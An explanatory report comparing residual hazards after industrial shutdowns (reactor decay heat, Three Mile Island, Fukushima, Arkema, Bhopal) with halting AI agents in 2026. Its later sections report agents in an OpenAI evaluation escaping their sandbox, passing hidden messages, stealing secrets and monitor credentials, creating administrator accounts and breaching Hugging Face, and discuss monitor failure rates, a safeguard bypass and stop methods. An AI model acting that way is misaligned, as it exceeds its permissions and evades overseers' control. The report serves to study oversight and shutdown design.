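Even a well-chosen shutdown, carried out in the right order, can leave a residual process, which is anything that continues after the stop and causes harm if nobody manages it. Examples include radioactive decay, a slow reaction in a container of chemicals and, when people halt AI agents, a half-finished change to a running service. Reactors are the best-understood case because physicists can calculate the decay heat in advance. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the scram worked, but fuel still melted because cooling was inadequate afterwards.

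### Why a stopped core stays hot

When a uranium nucleus splits, the fragments usually have too many neutrons to be stable. They change step by step into stable atoms, mostly through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Many fragments also emit gamma rays. The fuel and its surroundings absorb the electrons and gamma rays and get hotter. Almost half of the decay energy leaves as neutrinos, which pass out of the building without heating anything.

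Some kinds of fragment have half-lives of less than a second, while iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and caesium-137 one of thirty years. A running reactor therefore accumulates fragments that have not yet decayed. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts their contribution at 6 to 7% of the reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) in a core that produces 3,000 MW of heat.

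Control rods cannot stop this process, because a fragment needs no neutron to decay. Cooling the fuel doesn't slow the decay either, because the rate depends on the nucleus and is practically the same at any temperature a reactor can reach. Operators can carry the heat away, but the fuel's heat production falls only with time. In a coal or gas plant, by contrast, only the modest amount of heat stored in the equipment remains once the fire goes out, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992).

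### How much heat, and for how long

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner introduced the first method of estimating decay heat in the 1940s. They relied on the statistics of fission, according to *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020), rather than following every kind of fragment. The approximation that carries their names is

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

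where P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time it had been running, both in seconds. The first term alone would describe a reactor that had been running forever. The second subtracts the heat of fragments that a real reactor has not had time to make.

Take a 3,000 MW core that has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after a scram, the formula gives

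0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 0.010

or 1% of full power, which is 30 MW. Boiling a kilogram of water that is already at 100 °C takes about 2.26 megajoules, so 30 MW can boil away 48 tonnes in an hour.

| Time since the scram | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | about 11 tonnes an hour |

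The heat falls quickly at first, as the short-lived fragments decay, and then more and more slowly. A single half-life describes this badly. In a worked example, a U.S. Department of Energy handbook assumes that the decay heat of a reactor running at 120 MW starts at 7% of that power and halves every hour, which leaves about 2 kilowatts after 12 hours. If that reactor had run for a year, the Way-Wigner formula would give about 650 kilowatts, more than 300 times as much. The handbook calls the single half-life a rough approximation for a limited period and warns that decay heat stays significant for weeks and even months.

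Decay heat also depends on how long the reactor has run. If the 3,000 MW core had run for only one day, it would give off about 2.5 MW one day after the scram, instead of 13 MW.

The formula is approximate. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that published constants differ by several percent and that such formulas can be expected to overestimate the heat of spent fuel by up to a factor of two. It also reports a failed search for the formula in the papers usually cited for it. The Department of Energy's rule of thumb is even higher, at 2% of full power after an hour and 1% after a day.

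For design work, engineers have replaced the formula with the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-5.1, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors* (2014), which has since had a successor edition. Argonne National Laboratory's *Decay Heat* explains the method. For each of four fissionable isotopes, the standard describes the heat that follows one fission as the sum of 23 terms, each shrinking at its own rate, as if the fission fragments fell into 23 groups with different half-lives. The user adds up the contributions from the reactor's whole power history. The standard also covers heat from heavier atoms, such as neptunium-239, that form when uranium absorbs a neutron without splitting, and gives a method for estimating the uncertainty.

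### Three Mile Island: a scram in seconds and an uncovered core in two hours

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine tripped within two seconds. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction.

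The relief valve should have closed about five seconds later, but it stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape. A control-room lamp showed that power to the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core, because the reactor vessel was normally full. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure. Steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into that tank, so the reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

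Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to add about 1,000 gallons (3.8 tonnes) of water a minute, roughly three times the average rate at which the reactor lost water over the first 100 minutes. But the operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they switched off one pump and cut the other's flow to less than a tenth of the original total. If they had left the pumps alone, the stuck valve would have been a minor problem.

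The pumps that circulated water through the core then began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. By 5:41 the operators had turned off all four. EPRI's *TMI-2 accident*, an analysis by the American power industry's research institute, puts the start of core uncovery at about 113 minutes after the turbine trip. The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak, but emergency water did not flow steadily until 202 minutes after the trip. By then much of the core had overheated, and part of it melted. The containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material. According to the NRC, the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

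The plant had electricity, water and working pumps throughout. But the operators had no measurement of the water above the core, and without one they turned off the equipment that would have protected the fuel.

### Fukushima Daiichi Units 2 and 3: cooling without electric pumps

At Fukushima the crews lost power as well as their instruments. TEPCO reports that all the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake of March 11, 2011, and that emergency diesel generators took over when the outside supply failed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami knocked out the emergency supply too.

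Unit 1 depended on its isolation condensers, which were idle at that moment. Units 2 and 3 instead had reactor core isolation cooling, in which steam from the hot core spins a small turbine that drives a pump, sending water into the reactor. A larger system, high-pressure coolant injection, works the same way. The American Nuclear Society lists both among the systems that need no alternating current, though they normally need batteries for their valves and controls. Both discharge their used steam into the suppression chamber, a large ring-shaped vessel half full of water. They take heat out of the core but leave it inside the containment, so they can only postpone the need for other cooling.

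| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scram | March 11, 14:47 | March 11, 14:47 |
| All alternating current lost | March 11, 15:41 | March 11, 15:38 |
| Batteries | Lost in the flood | Survived |
| Steam-driven cooling ended | March 14, about 13:00 | March 13, 2:42 |
| Time it lasted without power | 69 hours | 35 hours, with a one-hour gap |
| Fire engines began adding water | March 14, about 19:54 | March 13, about 9:25 |

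Luck had a lot to do with Unit 2's long respite. The IAEA's *Unit 2 Sequence of Events* records that the steam-driven pump stopped automatically at 15:28 because the reactor was full, and that operators restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the blackout. After the blackout, they could neither control the pump nor see whether it was working. That evening TEPCO warned the government that the fuel might be uncovered by 21:40, but at 21:50 a restored gauge showed 3.4 metres of water above the fuel. The crew's first attempt to reach the pump room failed because water rushed out when they opened the doors. At 2:20 on March 12, they confirmed from pressure gauges in the reactor building that the pump was running.

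The heat meanwhile collected in the suppression chamber, which had reached 146 °C by the morning of March 14. On March 13, the site superintendent had ordered workers to prepare to pump in seawater as a precaution. They finished the line at 11:00 the next day, and at 11:01 an explosion at Unit 3 wrecked it. The blast also closed a valve that the crew needed to vent the containment. The valve was fail-closed, so they had been using a portable generator and a compressor to hold it open. After the blast, they could not reopen it.

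By 13:00 the pressure in Unit 2's reactor was rising and the water level was falling, and the staff concluded that the pump had failed. The seawater line was ready again at 14:43, but the fire engines could not push water into the reactor until somebody lowered its pressure, which was about 70 times atmospheric pressure. Operators tried to open one relief valve after another with car batteries and succeeded at about 18:00. By their estimate, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel half an hour earlier. A fire engine then ran out of fuel, which delayed the seawater further.

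By then, after three days of decay, a core of Unit 2's size (2,381 MW) would have been producing only about 7 or 8 MW of heat, or about a third of one percent of full power. Even so, the fuel was only about four and a half hours from being uncovered when the pump failed.

The flood did not reach Unit 3's batteries, which the National Academies found could run the cooling systems for up to 36 hours. The smaller pump stopped at 11:36 on March 12. The Government of Japan could not establish why in its report, but suspected exhausted batteries. Operators reset the pump, but according to TEPCO a steam valve closed again at once. The larger pump started automatically at 12:35 when the water level fell. Operators switched it off at 2:42 the next morning because its turbine was running slowly and they feared it would break. They planned to use a fire pump instead, but the weakened batteries could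 not open the relief valves, and no water entered the reactor for almost seven hours.

Unit 3 therefore lost its cooling 34 hours earlier than Unit 2, despite having more working equipment. Battery power let the crew stop one cooling system but did not ensure that they could start another. It would have been safer to lower the reactor's pressure and start water flowing from the fire pump before switching off the system that was still running.

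The fuel in the storage pools also needed cooling. Unit 4 had been shut down for inspection since the previous November and all its fuel was in a pool, but that fuel still gave off about 2 MW of heat.

### Arkema Crosby: a reaction that refrigeration was holding back

Chemical plants can have residual processes without radioactivity. The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which contain a weak bond between two oxygen atoms. This bond breaks more easily as the temperature rises, and the broken molecules release heat. Arkema kept some of its products below freezing to prevent this.

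The danger is a runaway reaction. Suppose a trailer of peroxide produces 100 watts of heat at 0 °C, and twice as much for every 10 degrees above that. It loses 50 watts through its walls for each degree the load is warmer than the outside air. On a 30-degree day without refrigeration, the load first warms to 30 °C, where it produces 800 watts and loses none. At 40 °C it produces 1,600 watts and loses 500, and at 50 °C it produces 3,200 and loses 1,000. Because the load always produces more heat than it loses, it keeps getting hotter until it decomposes violently or catches fire.

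In August 2017, Arkema stopped production before Hurricane Harvey arrived and left about a dozen workers to look after the plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that floodwater disabled the normal power supply, the backup generators and a backup cooling system that used liquid nitrogen. The crew moved the peroxides from their cold warehouses into nine refrigerated trailers, but rising water also threatened the trailers' cooling units. On August 29 the crew had to leave, and the authorities evacuated more than 200 residents from within a mile and a half.

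The first trailer caught fire on August 31. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, many of them police officers and other responders on a highway through the evacuation zone. More trailers burned the next day, and on September 3 the authorities set fire to the rest. In all, about 160 tonnes of peroxide burned. This was a common-cause failure, because Arkema had several layers of protection but a single flood could defeat them all.

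Cooling peroxide nearly stops its reaction, so a cold load can remain safe for as long as the refrigeration works. But it doesn't become safer with time, because almost all of the peroxide is still there after a month. Reactor fuel produces decay heat whatever its temperature, but the heat decreases every day. A stopped reactor therefore needs cooling until the heat is small, whereas unstable chemicals need cooling until their owners use, destroy or move them.

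### Bhopal: a dangerous stock in an idle unit

Stopping production also leaves the stored material where it is. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the unit that made methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, had not produced any for about six weeks by the night of December 2, 1984, but one tank still held about 40 tonnes. That night, water got into the tank and reacted with the liquid, giving off heat that made the liquid boil and sped up the reaction. Gas escaped, spread over the city and killed thousands of people.

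How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while other investigators blamed the washing of nearby pipes. The plant's managers had turned off the tank's refrigeration months earlier, and the flare that could have burned the gas was out of service for repairs. Unlike decay heat, this reaction began only after production had stopped. The stored material needed cooling, monitoring and working safeguards whether or not the unit was running.

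### Backup power

The most direct way to keep cooling a stopped plant is to give it more than one source of electricity. Reactors have batteries, diesel generators and connections to the outside grid. The batteries usually last for hours and the generators for days, so each source is meant to give people time to restore another.

This works if the event that cuts off the grid leaves the backup and everything connected to it undamaged. One of Unit 2's diesel generators was air-cooled and stood above the flood, but the IAEA notes that its switchgear was in the basement. Mobile generators are also vulnerable where they connect to the plant. By the morning of March 12, 2011, there were 19 power-supply trucks at Fukushima. Workers used one to restore part of Unit 1's low-voltage supply at 15:30, but six minutes later an explosion at the unit damaged the cable.

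Designers therefore need to check what could cut the path from the fuel tank to the pump motor at any point, and how long the stored energy lasts. A battery that can run a valve for eight hours is enough only if the valve is no longer needed by then or somebody can recharge the battery.

### Passive cooling and the grace period

Passive cooling relies on natural forces such as gravity and convection instead of powered pumps. Hot water is lighter than cold water, so it rises from the core to a heat exchanger above, gives up its heat, and sinks back. According to the Department of Energy's handbook, many reactors can remove decay heat this way.

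The AP1000, a pressurized water reactor from the American company Westinghouse, uses a series of such steps:

1. Valves open when they lose air pressure or power, and water begins to circulate between the core and a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment.
2. After some hours the tank boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel.
3. Water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the vessel and evaporates, while a natural draught of air carries the heat away.
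4. The condensed steam drains back into the inner tank and can boil again.

The AP1000 reactor is designed to stay safe for 72 hours with no human action and no AC power. After that, people have to refill the roof tank.

By a rough calculation using the Way-Wigner formula, the 3,000 MW core produces enough heat in the 72 hours after shutdown to boil about 1,500 tonnes of water, about three-fifths of an Olympic swimming pool. At the end of that time it still produces about 9.5 MW, enough to boil 15 tonnes an hour. A small fire pump can supply that much water, so the task on the fourth day is fairly simple if there is a pump, fuel, water and a usable path to the tank.

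Without such provisions, the grace period may be very short even for a cold reactor. If cooling fails a day after shutdown, when 200 tonnes of water at 50 °C surround the core, 13 megawatts of decay heat will warm that water by nearly one degree a minute and boil it in just under an hour.

Passive systems work only if their tanks are full and undamaged, their valves open, and nothing blocks the flow, as hydrogen can in an isolation condenser's tubes. The natural forces that drive the flow are weak compared with a pump, so a small obstruction or an unexpected pocket of gas matters more than it would in a pumped system.

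The 72 hours are enough only if help can arrive within three days. Unit 2 at Fukushima had almost as long. Its steam-driven pump ran for 69 hours after the blackout, and the crew still had no other water flowing when it failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AP1000, because Unit 2's crew didn't know how long they had, most of their instruments were dead, and they were handling several damaged reactors at once. But outside power did not return to Unit 2 until March 20, nine days after the earthquake. After a regional disaster, a three-day grace period protects the public only if people have already made arrangements for the fourth day and stored the equipment where the disaster is unlikely to reach it.

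### Keeping less of the dangerous material

A company can also reduce what remains after a stop. After Bhopal, some manufacturers changed their processes to make methyl isocyanate and use it up almost immediately, so that only a small amount existed at a time. A leak from a plant with ten kilograms in its pipes could still be serious, but it would be far smaller than the 40 tonnes released at Bhopal.

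A smaller stock doesn't depend on anything working during an emergency, unlike backup power or a cooling system. But it has to be chosen long in advance, and it can move the risk instead of removing it. If a factory keeps two days' supply of a toxic chemical instead of two months', it needs more frequent deliveries, and an accident on the road may happen closer to people's homes. Making the chemical on site only when needed avoids the deliveries, but then a shutdown involves two connected processes.

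Reactor owners have less freedom because the fission products form inside the fuel as it produces energy. They can build smaller reactors, and the U.S. Department of Energy says decay heat is of little concern in low-power research reactors that sit in a pool of water. They can also move old fuel out of crowded pools once it is cool enough to store in dry casks, where air removes the remaining heat. But a large power reactor that has just stopped still contains nearly all the fission products it had a minute earlier.

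### A minimum crew

The NRC's longstanding rule for a plant with one reactor requires at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift while the reactor is running. In cold shutdown the minimum is one of each, so the plant still needs half its licensed crew after the reactor has stopped.

The staffing minimum is based on the assumption that the instruments work, the next shift can reach the plant, and the people on duty understand the equipment well enough to run it by hand. Fukushima's crews had to read unfamiliar drawings, wire batteries to valves and check in person whether a pump was running, which takes many more people than monitoring a plant that is working properly. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room. When Unit 1 exploded on March 12, the emergency centre evacuated most of the people there and left three senior staff to continue, according to the IAEA.

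A plant that depends on its crew after a stop therefore needs trained relief workers and a place where people can work safely for days. If an emergency could force everyone to leave, the plant also has to remain safe without them. At Crosby, the first trailer caught fire two days after the last workers left.

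## What happened when AI developers stopped their own agents in 2026

Little has been published about AI companies halting their own agents, and most of it dates from the summer of 2026. The fullest account is OpenAI's August 26 technical report on agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The report gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can compare what the responders did with what the agents were doing at the same time.

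The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox meant to keep agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from agents running an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for the answers elsewhere. They left one another messages in a shared store of software packages and found ways to reach the internet through it.

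### June 27: an alarm and a decision not to stop

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and forbade internet access. On June 27, a security monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

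A plant engineer would call this a demand on which the sensor worked but the stop did not follow. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. A test that asks agents to attack software probably produces a lot of alarming traffic, so the responders may have mistaken a real alarm for an ordinary side effect. Plant operators who see many spurious trips learn to suspect the instruments in much the same way. The responders also did not yet know that agents had gained administrator access to the package store the day before. They found the evidence only on July 5.

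### July 5 to 7: a partial stop and a quick restart

The agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered an unauthorized account and scripts that let agents run their own commands. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after opening a security incident, they had a rebuilt store running with some of the known weaknesses blocked. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

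Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which worked by a different method.

The repair had closed particular routes without changing the reasons agents looked for them. The test still included impossible tasks. The research model had also gone through part of its training while the first message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such routes. When the evaluations restarted, the same kind of agent, given the same kind of task, found another flaw. The owners of the Salem reactor made a similar mistake in 1983 when they restarted it with the worn breakers still in place, though OpenAI's responders, unlike them, knew that something had gone wrong.

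Between July 11 and 13, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the attack on July 16.

### July 19: five and a half hours from alarm to stop

OpenAI's main stop began on July 19, after agents turned to the company's own infrastructure. The times below are in UTC.

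| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens, and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine that hosts the package store |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account |

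The most serious events in this list came after the alert. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face and needed time to interpret the alert, but the evaluation kept running while they investigated.

Much remained to clean up after the agents' runs were ended. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six processes that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut the research sandboxes' outside network access and eventually removed the package store from that environment. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the compromised computing cluster, its database and its storage.

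Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that all workloads using the family of research models had shut down, and OpenAI locked the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) related to the model at issue and its derivatives. OpenAI didn't explain in its report what was still running two days after the earlier shutdown. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI took ten days from the first stop to find this last known checkpoint, whereas position indicators in a reactor can show operators whether each control rod has gone in.

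Other agents could also use what the agents left behind. On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different unreleased model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to make themselves administrators again. The original agents did not need to be running. Like the chemical stored at Bhopal, and unlike decay heat, such material may stay dangerous until someone removes it or makes it useless, for example by changing the keys. Whether halted agents have a safe state therefore depends partly on what they leave behind.

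Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had demanded information from OpenAI, points out that their review covered only June 26 to July 13. The account of the July 19 stop therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers to validate key findings. Casar also objects that OpenAI let evaluations continue after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI did so in June, but in July it interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations for about two days.

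### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how people are supposed to decide whether to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects concerning activity.

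If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They may also stop it sooner.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the evaluation kept running because responders saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had covered that alarm, they would have had to show that it was false, and they couldn't have, because agents were moving through the network. On July 19, a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

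The rule still differs from a reactor's automatic trip, which takes seconds and needs no human decision. OpenAI's target times allow up to half an hour for the alert and another half hour for the decision. That would usually have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters of them. It might not have been fast enough inside OpenAI, where an agent created an administrator account 49 minutes after agents took control of the host machine.

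A cut cable trips a reactor, but under the 30-minute rule, agents keep running until a person acts. If the page gets lost or everyone is asleep, the activity continues, so the rule is the human equivalent of an energise-to-trip circuit.

OpenAI plans to remove part of this weakness with infrastructure that terminates an evaluation if paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time". But the mechanism would still depend on an alarm. If the monitor failed or missed what an agent was doing, staff would get no page and no countdown would start. A closer equivalent of de-energise-to-trip would let agents run only while a working monitor kept renewing their permission. Even that would not help if the monitor mistook an attack for normal work.

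Mistakes of that kind may be common. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A shutdown function that depended on this monitor would have failed in more than half of the attack runs, whereas the lowest safety integrity level for plants allows no more than one failure in ten demands. The test concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and real incidents may be easier or harder to spot. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but that judgement was made in hindsight about one known incident.

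People presumably get half an hour because some alarms are false. If pausing agents does as little harm as a needless scram, it would be better to pause first and investigate afterwards. If a pause could ruin an expensive training run or leave a system half-changed, a short delay makes more sense, and its length should depend on how much damage the agents could do in that time.

OpenAI already accepts automatic stops in its products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitoring for its newer model Astra automatically stops activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface simply stops. The company warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A false alarm in these products usually interrupts one task for one customer, which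 is much less disruptive than stopping a large experiment.

OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It is also building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. The tool would resemble the shutdown levels on an offshore platform, because responders could stop one dangerous group of agents without stopping them all. OpenAI started on the tool after the incident, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do this in July.

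### The August pauses and Astra

The July breach led to broader and slower stops. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

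Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, raised a separate concern. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that an internal policy had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold.

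This was closer to a controlled shutdown than to a trip. OpenAI acted because of what Astra might be able to do, before any reported misconduct by Astra. Staff could decide case by case what to stop, and Astra work that met the new requirements continued. The company also chose the order of the restart, moving safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first.

On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and so was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company restarted that run on August 28. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

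### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's stop in June had a different cause. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government demanded that Anthropic withdraw both models.

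The shutdown took longer than the 90 minutes people often cite. According to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes. The models were still available when that deadline passed. Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

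The order barred only foreign nationals from access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A narrower stop would have required a way to separate users, which the company had not built beforehand.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous, since weaker models could find the same flaws, but trained a new safety classifier to block the technique. The government approved access to Mythos for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

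Any agents running on the two models would have lost access to them, so the withdrawal was also a test of halting agents, though a mild one because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers and engineers could move work to an older Claude model, which they could not do if the company had to halt all its agents. Neither of Anthropic's statements describes what happened to tasks under way when access ended.

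### What the companies have published about the effect on their own work

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. Its head of safety, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only available figure is for the new monitoring, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use for inference. OpenAI also says the agents' activity in July did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

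The only published effects of the July 5 stop are the package store outage and a two-day interruption of cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that the Astra pause delayed parts of the model's development and release, but does not separate this delay from the effects of the Hugging Face response.

Anthropic has published even less. Axios reports that the June order had an immediate effect inside the company because many foreign-born employees needed the models. In its two statements, Anthropic apologizes to customers or thanks them for their patience, but doesn't mention lost research time, delayed repairs or work that employees had to do by hand.

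None of these stops tested how a company would manage without its agents. In mid-August, while OpenAI still had many research workloads on hold, agents accounted for more working time than people in its research organization. The pauses delayed experiments and training, but they must have left much of the agents' everyday work running. Agents could still help engineers write code and repair systems.

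### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for stops in a much larger set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions. Perez excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. A stop could be an automatic cutoff, a decision by a company, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, or an order from a court or government agency. Roughly 80% of the incidents had no stop.

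Perez also asked what was missing in cases where a stop was possible but absent. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. OpenAI's experience only partly fits this pattern. On June 27 its staff had the authority to stop their own evaluation, and probably some technical means, but they judged a stop unnecessary.

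The 80% figure doesn't measure how often an attempted stop fails. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so if a company halts an agent before it does harm, the case may never appear. Some harms, such as a false statement that people have already read, may be over before anyone could intervene. Few incidents in the data involved agents. The snapshot dates from May 2026, so it contains none of the stops OpenAI and Anthropic made that summer.

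The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but most incidents had no stop, which made chance agreement likely. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that the models would have agreed in about 63% of incidents by chance. They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules fixed in advance, but the finding about missing technical means depends on these less reliable feasibility judgments.

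## Whether halted AI agents have a safe state

After OpenAI stopped its misbehaving agents in July, responders still had to delete the administrator accounts the agents had created and rebuild a computing cluster. Plant designers decide in advance what condition a shutdown should leave behind. A sceptic could argue that no such condition exists for agents:

1. A shutdown system needs a state that is safe to enter whenever the stop comes.
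2. Agents stopped in the middle of a task leave half-finished changes.
3. Infrastructure with half-finished changes in it is not safe.
4. Cutting agents off therefore doesn't reach a safe state.

### An invented example: 260 services out of 400

Suppose a company runs 400 internal services that sign their messages with the secret half of a key, so that anyone with the public half can check that the messages are genuine. The secret half may have leaked, so agents are rushing to install a new key on one service after another. Each service can hold only one key at a time, so services with the new key and services with the old one reject each other's messages.

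Other agents are migrating a database by moving customer accounts from an old table to a new one. They copy a batch into the new table and then delete it from the old one. The agents have also scheduled a job to destroy the company's stored copy of the old key at midnight, and have emailed 30 customers the new public half, telling them to discard the old one.

At 14:00 someone decides to stop the agents. By then, the agents have updated 260 services and copied one batch of accounts, but they have not yet deleted the originals.

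If everything freezes at that moment, 36,400 of the 79,800 possible pairs of services (260 × 140), or about 46%, cannot communicate. Whoever has the leaked key can still forge messages to the 140 services that use it. Some customers have an account in both tables and may get two bills. After midnight, any of the 140 services that restarts will have no key to load.

### Three ways to cut the agents off

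Killing all the agents' processes is the closest equivalent of a category 0 stop, which cuts a machine's power immediately. The killed agents cannot act, but their credentials still work, so a child agent (one that another agent started) could go on using them from a machine nobody has checked. The kill may also destroy the agents' notes on which services they have updated.

It is also hard to know what "all" includes. Perez lists six places where people can halt such a system: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the system at any one of these places doesn't stop everything. If the model produces no more output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power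 may corrupt the logs people need to work out what happened.

A company can instead revoke the agents' credentials and leave the 400 services running. This is also a category 0 stop, because it removes the agents' power to act, although their programs keep running. The agents may still act for a while, just as a heavy machine coasts after its power is cut, because some systems accept an access token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. A one-hour token may therefore give an agent up to another hour. Revocation also misses any accounts that the agents created and nobody has found. If the agents share the services' credentials, revoking those credentials takes the services down too.

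A read-only pause resembles category 2, a controlled stop that leaves the power on. The agents finish their current step and can then read but not write. People can ask them what they have done, and let them continue if the alarm was false. However, an agent that can read may still collect secrets, and even a request to load a web page can carry them out of the company, so the pause should also block outside connections. Like ExxonMobil's standby condition at Torrance, the pause needs rules for what people must watch and how long it may last, and in this case somebody has to act before midnight.

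| Way of stopping | Stop category | Hazard it removes | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill all processes | 0 | Any further step by the killed agents | Working credentials, unknown child agents, lost notes |
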